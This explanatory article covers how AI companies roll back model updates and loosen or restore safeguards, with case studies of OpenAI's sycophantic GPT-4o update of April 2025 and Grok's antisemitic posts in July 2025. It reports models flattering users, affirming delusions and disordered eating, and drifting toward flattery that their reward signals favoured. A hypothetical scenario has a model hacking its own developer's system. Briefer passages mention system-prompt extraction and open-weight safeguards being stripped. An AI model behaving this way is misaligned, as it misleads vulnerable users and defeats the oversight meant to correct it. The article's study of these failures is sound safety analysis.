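# Reverting an AI safeguard after deployment: when it should happen and who decides

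## What it means to revert a safeguard

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep changing them after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, and add or remove filters. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model in public use from causing harm, whether the company trains it into the model, writes it into the instructions, runs it as a separate filter or sets it as a policy. A reversal undoes all or part of a change to a model or its safeguards. Engineers call it a rollback when the company does this by restoring an earlier version of the model.

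Reversal can mean two different decisions. A company may withdraw an update that made its model less safe. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own good. A company may also loosen a safeguard that does more harm than good, such as a filter that keeps blocking biology students.

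Withdrawing a bad update is usually cautious, and a company that does it by mistake mostly loses some improvements for a while, whereas loosening a safeguard by mistake lets harm through. Mistaken blocks are also easier to notice. Users complain at once when a filter blocks their harmless requests (false positives), but the harmful requests it lets through (false negatives) may be discovered months later or never, and the harm it prevents leaves no trace. Complaints alone will therefore make a working filter look worse than it is. Filters do fail in both directions, however. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, reviewed serious incidents at Microsoft and found that filter malfunctions made up 3.8% of them. Some let harmful content out and others blocked valid requests.

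### Four layers, four speeds

How quickly a company can undo a change, and how much else it disturbs, depends on where it made the change.

The deepest layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and produce its answers. Engineers have no dependable way to remove a single unwanted behavior from the weights, so the company either trains the model further or goes back to a saved version. Going back is quicker, but it undoes more than the unwanted behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update to GPT-4o combined many adjustments that staff had tested separately. A rollback removes all of them, including those that worked. The April 2025 rollback still took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

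OpenAI had already reduced the problem the night before by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. A company can change this text for everyone in minutes. But the lines of a prompt interact with one another and with the model, so small edits can have unexpected effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. To make its programming tool Claude Code less wordy, the company told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After release, staff ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

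Another change in the same account took much longer to undo, apparently for reasons that had little to do with engineering. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to cut waiting times. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Switching a default back is very easy, yet Anthropic did it only on April 7, after trying several redesigns to make the setting easier to find. Neither change was a safety measure, but safety instructions sit in the same kind of prompt, and a company can be just as slow to decide about them.

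Classifiers are easier to undo cleanly. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and either blocks the ones it scores as risky or hands them to a less capable model (a fallback). Because it is separate from the main model, the company can change the score at which it blocks, exempt a group of users, or switch it off without changing the main model. A laxer setting blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Reducing both errors requires a better classifier, which takes longer to build.

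The last kind of safeguard is written policy. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision to it on August 18, 2026. The revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and it removed some outdated guidance. A company can revise or restore such a document in an afternoon. The model's behaviour changes only once someone applies the new wording in training, prompts or classifiers, so reverting the document may change nothing for users. A company can also change what its model does without changing the document.

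### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers the company controls. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, so anyone can download and run it, and whoever holds a copy controls that copy in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can push a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open model cannot roll back existing copies, and people may ignore its updates.

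According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and users can trivially disable their filters. People have already fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove the safeguards. A developer can publish a safer version and take down its download page, but neither step changes the copies people already have. An overly strict open model is a smaller problem because users can loosen it themselves.

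Checking customers' identities and filtering requests both depend on controlling the point where users meet the model, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore places most of the safeguarding work before release, starting with the training data, and leaves the rest to the wider network of companies and users around the model.

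### How a change reaches users

A company that keeps control of its model can test a change before committing to it. In a staged release, it opens access gradually while watching how people adopt the model. If something goes wrong early, fewer people have encountered the fault or come to depend on the new behaviour.

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it tested models before launch. Staff first ran a candidate model through automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff then spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests, and the ones that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use.

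Randomisation makes an A/B test good at showing whether a change caused a difference. But the company sees only the differences it measures, and rare ones need a very large trial. An illustration shows how large. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of some serious harm, roughly the share of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI has estimated possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that an update would raise this to 0.10%. The company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of users in each group is

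n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.0010. The answer is about 148,000 users in each group, of whom around 104 in one and 148 in the other would show the harm.

With 10,000 users in each group, the company would expect a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% to show up as seven cases against ten, a gap that chance often produces. The trial would detect the rise only about one time in nine. Yet it has an 80% chance of detecting that the share of users who like the answers has gone from 50% to 52%. A small A/B test can therefore correctly show that people prefer an update and miss that it hurts a few of them. Among 100 million users, the rise would mean 30,000 more people harmed.

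A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 296,000 users for a trial. But it has to decide beforehand to count the harm, and it needs a way to recognise a case of it. A thumbs-up button does not provide that.

Monitoring after release has to catch whatever the trial misses. It can help to set a trigger metric, a measurement that starts a review or a reversal once it passes a set level. Chen and colleagues describe a simple alarm that went off when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Alarms like this work well for crashes but badly when a model returns a flattering or dangerous answer, because the software records the call as successful. In the Microsoft data, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. The monitors' false-alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% against 3.8%.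 The records end in February 2024, when nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, so the gap may well have narrowed since. It had not gone away by spring 2026, when Anthropic found early reports of trouble in Claude Code hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

Once engineers know about a fault, they often undo the change before they can explain what went wrong. In the Microsoft study, rollbacks resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents and code fixes only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. Most of these incidents were ordinary failures such as outages, where nobody argues for keeping the fault. Deciding whether to revert a safeguard is harder when some users want it and others hate it.

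Developers who build products on a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, can choose an exact version, and this gives them some protection from sudden changes. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind each model ID stay the same and that any update gets a new ID. (Some older models also have short names that point to the latest version, so the model behind those names can change.) The promise does not cover the systems around the model, including the safety classifiers. A developer can therefore keep using the same version and still find that a classifier has started to block requests that previously went through.

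Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner over safety or compliance concerns. The version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the announcement. Until then, a developer who dislikes its successor can keep using it, but users of the ChatGPT app have no such guarantee.

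### The Deployment Corrections framework

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest early plan for pulling back a model already in use. It draws on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. The plan is meant for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and covers only models whose developers control access. Its main point is that a company has many options short of switching the model off.

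| Response | What it can involve |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text that the model can take in, stop customers from fine-tuning it, limit how far it acts on its own |
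| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Pull the model from the market, power off its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

A company can combine these. It might keep a model running for hospitals and the energy sector while everyone else goes back to an older one. However, the older version is not always safe. O'Brien and colleagues note that full removal may have to include previous versions when nobody knows whether they share the fault.

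The plan has four stages. In preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response and writes down who may decide. During monitoring, staff sort real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones upwards. In execution, the company contains the damage, fixes the cause and tells customers and the relevant authorities. In recovery, it tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to restore service and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

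One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios shows how preparation helps. A model starts giving answers unrelated to users' requests. When 3% of responses draw complaints, an automatic limit cuts off access for everyone except a short list of essential customers. By five in the morning, the security team has concluded that somebody is hacking the system, though the hacker turns out to be the model itself. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further authorisation. If the leader's authority had not been settled in advance, the model would have kept running until someone who could approve the shutdown woke up.

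A sudden shutdown can break a customer's product, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers beforehand. The fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should require these fallbacks, state plainly that the developer may restrict the model, and make exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Without those exceptions, the developer may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. For some uses, it is better not to use AI at all, even if a good fallback exists.

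Reversals were expected to get harder as models spread. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for other products to depend on it. A company that pulls a widely used model risks its reputation and may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

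The framework gives far less guidance on loosening a safeguard. In its scenarios, the company lifts restrictions only after it has dealt with the original danger. The framework barely addresses filters that were a mistake from the start, beyond advice to tune the monitoring so that it raises fewer false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues also left open what a company should have to show before it redeploys a model.

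Later work has added less than one might hope. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) covers similar ground and adds regular drills and blame-free reviews, so that staff speak honestly. It also notes that companies have so far revoked access only over comparatively minor incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a standard playbook on when to cut off access or roll back a model as work to be done. No one seems to know how well reversals work, either. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and gave corrective and restrictive actions their own category. They recorded what the press reported that organisations did, but did not study whether the organisations really did it or whether it helped.

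### When to revert before the facts are in

False alarms are costly, and so is waiting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for drastic measures such as shutdown. A second illustration, again with invented numbers, puts that advice into arithmetic. A company suspects that a recent change does harm but needs some days to find out. It should revert now if

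p·H·D > (1 − p)·B·D + S

Here p is the chance that the change is harmful, H is the daily harm if it is, B is the daily benefit if it isn't, D is the number of days needed to find out, and S is the cost of switching back. The left side is the harm the company should expect from waiting, and the right side is what it should expect to lose by reverting.

If the chance of harm is 20%, H is 10, B is 1 and D is 7, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 10 × 7 = 14. The expected loss from reverting is 0.8 × 1 × 7 = 5.6, plus S. If S is 5, the total is 10.6 and the company should revert, even though the change is probably fine. If S is 10, the total is 15.6 and the company should wait. The two options have equal expected losses when S is 8.4.

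The layer matters because S depends on it. A prompt edit has a small S, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify it. Rolling back weights that thousands of products rely on has a large S, though prepared fallbacks reduce it. Time also matters. With S at 10, the company should revert if it needs nine days to find out, but not if it needs seven.

The rule leaves out some switching costs. A company that waits and then finds harm must pay to switch, and one that reverts and finds none must pay again to restore the change. If both switches cost the same, including these costs gives 15 for waiting and 14.6 for reverting when S is 5, and 16 for waiting and 23.6 for reverting when S is 10. Reverting is therefore still better when S is 5, though only slightly, and waiting is still better when S is 10.

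The same inequality applies to a filter that may block too much, but H is now the daily loss from the harmless work it stops, and B is the harm it prevents each day. Blocked requests are fairly easy to count. If B includes a small chance of catastrophe, nobody can estimate it reliably, and the decision depends mainly on who gets to make that guess.

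## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short statement at the end of April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a much longer one on May 2. Most of what outsiders know about the internal argument comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

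The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the flattery. OpenAI did not mention in either of its explanations that the version it restored also had a problem with flattery.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In a one-paragraph release note, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. It did not mention that it had changed what it rewarded in training.

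Users began complaining immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) reported that when a user posed as someone with paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model gave affirmations about hunger to a user pretending to have an eating disorder. These users were testing the model and could recognize a bad answer, but someone who really held the delusion would have had much less reason to complain.

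OpenAI staff watched usage data and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That evening, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025), Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company edited the system prompt. On Monday the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, starting with free users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported Altman's Tuesday post, which said that the rollback had reached all free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. The faulty version had been in use for about five days at most.

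Nobody outside the company knows exactly what the Sunday patch contained, but a plausible copy exists. A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from the model both before and after the reversal. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quoted the lines that had changed. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to "be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the copies are genuine, OpenAI had explicitly asked for some of the sycophantic behaviour.

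Rewording a system prompt can quickly reduce flattery, but it may also make the model cold towards people who need some kindness. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said in a public question session after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model something like disagreeing gracefully. Newer evidence for this comes from *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model can avoid sycophancy and still offer support when it is warranted. A prompt telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, but all eight also did worse in scenarios where the user deserved some validation. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

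### How ratings became flattery

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model like GPT-4o learns to imitate good example answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

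The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that this signal and the update's other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

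Some invented numbers can show how changes that pass separately may fail together. Suppose that training scores each answer as

R = (1 − w)·P + w·U

where P is the score from the main signal, U is the score from signals that favour agreeable answers, and w is the share of the weight that U carries. A candid answer gets P = 0.7 and U = 0.5. A flattering answer gets P = 0.5 and U = 0.8. The flattering answer wins once w passes 0.4.

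Suppose that engineers prepare three changes, and each moves 0.15 of the weight to U. With any one of them, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.545, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. With all three, w is 0.45 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.635 to 0.61. The lead is tiny, but training repeatedly pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher.

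OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and it published no experiment retraining the model without the ratings signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was more confident internally, where several teams analyzed the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The role of memory is less certain. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

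It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In April, OpenAI described learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as ordinary practice, but in May it listed this signal as new in the update. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, took the May account to mean that OpenAI had never rewarded a model this way before. Anthropic researchers had already found in 2022 that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it.

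### What the checks showed before launch

Engineers had built many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes. They picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and tried them on a small share of users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. The automated tests had also looked good.

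HH did badly only in hands-on testing, where Jang's Model Behavior team said it felt off. One member told the Times that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user with over-the-top language.

No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Goldman that it had an entire section on the subject. The company also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a condition for release.

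The good A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to help judge whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to flatter users would likely pass the test.

Return visits have a similar weakness, because people come back to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that is useful. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure on the grounds that returning users show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but OpenAI had reason to be careful with the measure. In a study that it began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes,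 since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but it is still poor evidence that users are better off.

OpenAI's May account left out the finding that HH brought people back more often. It became public only through the Times, six months later.

### Metrics against judgement

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of testers' subjective impressions when every number looked good. It launched the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The Times reported that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Neither account identifies who made the final decision, so we can conclude only that the people responsible for the product overruled, or at least did not act on, the concerns of the team responsible for the model's tone. That team evidently had no power to stop a launch.

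Accounts differ on how specific the Model Behavior team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed it in chat but never entered it as a formal test finding. The difference matters because ignoring a vague feeling that something is off is fairly easy to excuse, but a team that has already named the fault and opened a channel to discuss it has given a real warning.

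The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that expert testers should have a veto. In his view, if they collectively think a model feels wrong, the company should at least find out why before launching, and the people who want to launch should have to persuade the testers. The obvious objection is that testers will often be uneasy about a model that is merely different, so a veto could block many good updates.

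Which side is right depends on how often such hunches turn out to be correct, and OpenAI has not published that. A rough calculation suggests how to think about it anyway. Suppose that 5% of candidate updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers object to 60% of those but only 10% of the sound ones. After an objection, the odds of sycophancy are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 0.32

which is a probability of about 24%. Now add the A/B result. If 90% of sycophantic updates do well with users, compared with 60% of sound ones, the odds rise by a further factor of 1.5, and the probability becomes about 32%. (This assumes that the two checks err independently.) A strong A/B result should reassure the company about many possible faults. For flattery it should do the opposite, because flattery is one of the things that produces strong A/B results.

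With these numbers, two out of three updates that drew an objection would still be fine, so shelving them all would be wasteful. OpenAI could instead have waited a week or two and written a test for the specific thing its testers disliked. The downside would have been a short delay to some improvements in memory and mathematics.

### Complaints as an alarm

OpenAI acted to reverse the update within three days of finishing the rollout, without waiting to understand the cause. But the warning came mainly from annoyed users on social media, who noticed the flattery because it was so crude, and subtler flattery would have drawn fewer complaints. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, remarked at the time that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant".

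A different kind of signal had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this had put the behaviour "on our radar", but no reversal followed. The people writing were delighted with the product, and a company that looks for complaints can easily treat such messages as praise. At that time OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

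### Which version came back

OpenAI told users only that it had restored an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, the staff name for an update from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

The evidence favours GG. OpenAI lists updates to GPT-4o on January 29, March 27 and April 25 in its release notes, where it announced on April 29 that it had reverted "the most recent update". Reverting only the April update would have left the March update in place. Going back to the November 2024 version would also have removed the January update, which had extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI announced no such loss, and users would probably have noticed it.

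The mix-up is easy to understand because developers could reach the March version only as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI kept pointing at whichever version ChatGPT was using. The company said in March that it would bring the improvements to a dated version within weeks. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI never released a dated copy of the later GPT-4o, and the November 2024 version remains the most recent one that developers can pin. Anyone who looked up the previous version in the developer documentation would have found the November version.

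The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the flattery. Altman's Sunday post had criticised the last couple of updates, which included GG. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quoted him admitting on April 26 that the model still "glazes too much", glazing being slang for flattery. eWeek also traced the problem to the March 27 update. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. There may have been a sensible case for keeping GG, but OpenAI did not make it to users. It told them that balance had returned, two days after Altman had criticised the model it was restoring.

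The restored model was not quite the same product as before, because OpenAI later disclosed that it had also adjusted the system prompt. Users lost HH's improvements, and some missed its personality. Jang said a number of people had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled style, especially for brainstorming.

GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some such cases led to lawsuits. They did not sort the cases by model version, so the count cannot show how much harm OpenAI would have prevented by restoring the January version.

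### Measuring the flattery

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a direct comparison of HH and GG. Making one now would be hard because HH was online for only a few days and OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its developer service in February 2026. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* asked in May 2025 whether the rollback had fixed the problem at all, and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The best available evidence compares the restored GPT-4o with its successor.

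OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages chosen to tempt a model into flattery, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o, which OpenAI had called balanced, scored 0.145. This was nearly three times the 0.052 scored by its replacement, GPT-5's fast model. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

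The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, and a model trained this way can learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, raised the worry that punishing obvious flattery teaches models a subtler kind. Adler had made much the same point to Goldman in the spring.

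Independent researchers found a change in the same direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, split evenly between the two models and between the ChatGPT website and the developer API. Another model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and pushing back.

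On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered more often than it pushed back. The study was small, with 14 conversations per condition and only moderate agreement between the graders.

GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer service as on the website, although OpenAI describes the two as the same model. The website adds its own system prompt and other layers, and by September 2025 OpenAI was also sending some sensitive conversations to different models regardless of which one the user had chosen. These additions may have reduced the flattery that ChatGPT users saw, though the study could not separate their effects. Most published tests use the developer service because it is cheaper, so they may describe behavior that ordinary users never see.

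Researchers don't agree on what to measure either. *Syco-bench*, a test a developer built around the time of the incident, has four parts. One measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, and another measures whether it plays along with delusions. Scores on the four parts are weakly related, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The length of the test conversation also matters. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined first replies from 102 models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Of the models, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two models in its main experiment. In *FIGS*, however, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A test that stops at the first reply can therefore miss most failures, as can a brief check by an expert tester.

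### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's two accounts list many intended changes. Readers can check some of them against release notes and system cards from the following 15 months.

| Promise | Record |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5, with published results |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the numbers look good | Hard to check from documents about models that OpenAI did release |
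| Test more of what the Model Spec asks for | Partly kept, with new tests on emotional distress |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | No mention in the release notes up to August 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates and list known limitations | Partly kept |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept |

The promise about blocking launches matters most, because it addresses the mistake OpenAI made. The company committed to formally approving each model's behaviour, and to blocking a launch on testers' judgement alone if necessary. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a kind of veto and was stunned that it had not existed before. But OpenAI did not say whose judgement would count or who could overrule it.

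A smaller case followed within five weeks. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. It was progress that a trigger metric prompted this rollback, when in April it had taken angry users. But the case also shows that even an update to answer length, which sounds harmless, could still get through the checks with a fault. OpenAI's one-sentence public explanation did not say what kind of content was flagged.

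Testing became broader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, reported safety results for an update to a model already in use, covering how it responded to people in distress. Before April, the company had published such documents mainly for big launches.

OpenAI's record on release notes is mixed. Before the promise, it announced one GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. After the promise, it warned that an upgrade to voice mode in June 2025 might occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements, and in January 2026 it announced an edit to a system prompt that affected only personality. But its notes on updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May list improvements in style and no known limitations, although both updates changed the models'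 tone, which is what had gone wrong in April 2025.

OpenAI also did not always announce changes when it made them. On February 4, 2026, it disclosed that it had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10 and had accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting the same day, after users who had chosen longer reasoning had been getting less of it for 25 days.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it never promised to stop training on users' ratings, and Mowshowitz thought this left the underlying cause in place. The company also continued to care about return visits. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

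## Grok's instructions in 2025 and its image editing in 2026

OpenAI needed about a day to restore an older version of GPT-4o. In July 2025, when the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, could respond faster by switching the bot off and deleting some of its instructions. Six months later, people were using Grok to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed, and xAI took two weeks to introduce its main restriction.

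xAI owned X as well as Grok. (It now belongs to Musk's SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Grok has a public account on X, and anyone who mentions it in a post can get a public reply, so its faults are unusually easy to see.

### The lines xAI deleted

Outsiders could follow part of the July episode because Grok's system prompts were already public. In May 2025 someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI restored the previous version and then published the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

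Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that the line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line also required such claims to be well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and had removed the new line from the published prompt by that evening.

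Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a different set of lines. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had attached outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were live for 16 hours and, among other things, told Grok to be "maximally based" (slang for not caring whom you offend) and to distrust mainstream authority and media.

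xAI said it had run ablations, experiments that take out parts of a system to see which ones matter, and had traced the trouble to three lines. Willison (2025) reproduced them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

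The company deleted the whole set of attached instructions, reorganised the code and reran the posts that had triggered Grok's behaviour. It also said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. It gave no results from the ablations.

### Did those lines explain everything?

The timing supports xAI's account. The published "politically incorrect" line had been in the prompt for at least a day before the outdated instructions went live, and xAI noticed the bad posts the morning after those instructions did. The Decoder noted that xAI also kept the line in the prompt of its next model, Grok 4, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still there after a further revision. If the line had been the main cause, Grok 4 should have produced a similar burst of posts, but it doesn't seem to have.

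This explanation is incomplete. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant" with users, which fits the instruction to match their tone. But Engadget reported that Grok had in some cases brought up the Nazis unprompted, which copying a hateful user cannot explain. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too.

xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is fair if it means that nobody retrained the model that night. But an instruction only has an effect through the model that reads it, and the same lines might have made a differently trained model merely rude. An ablation can show that the posts stop when a line is gone. It can't show that the line would have been harmful anywhere else.

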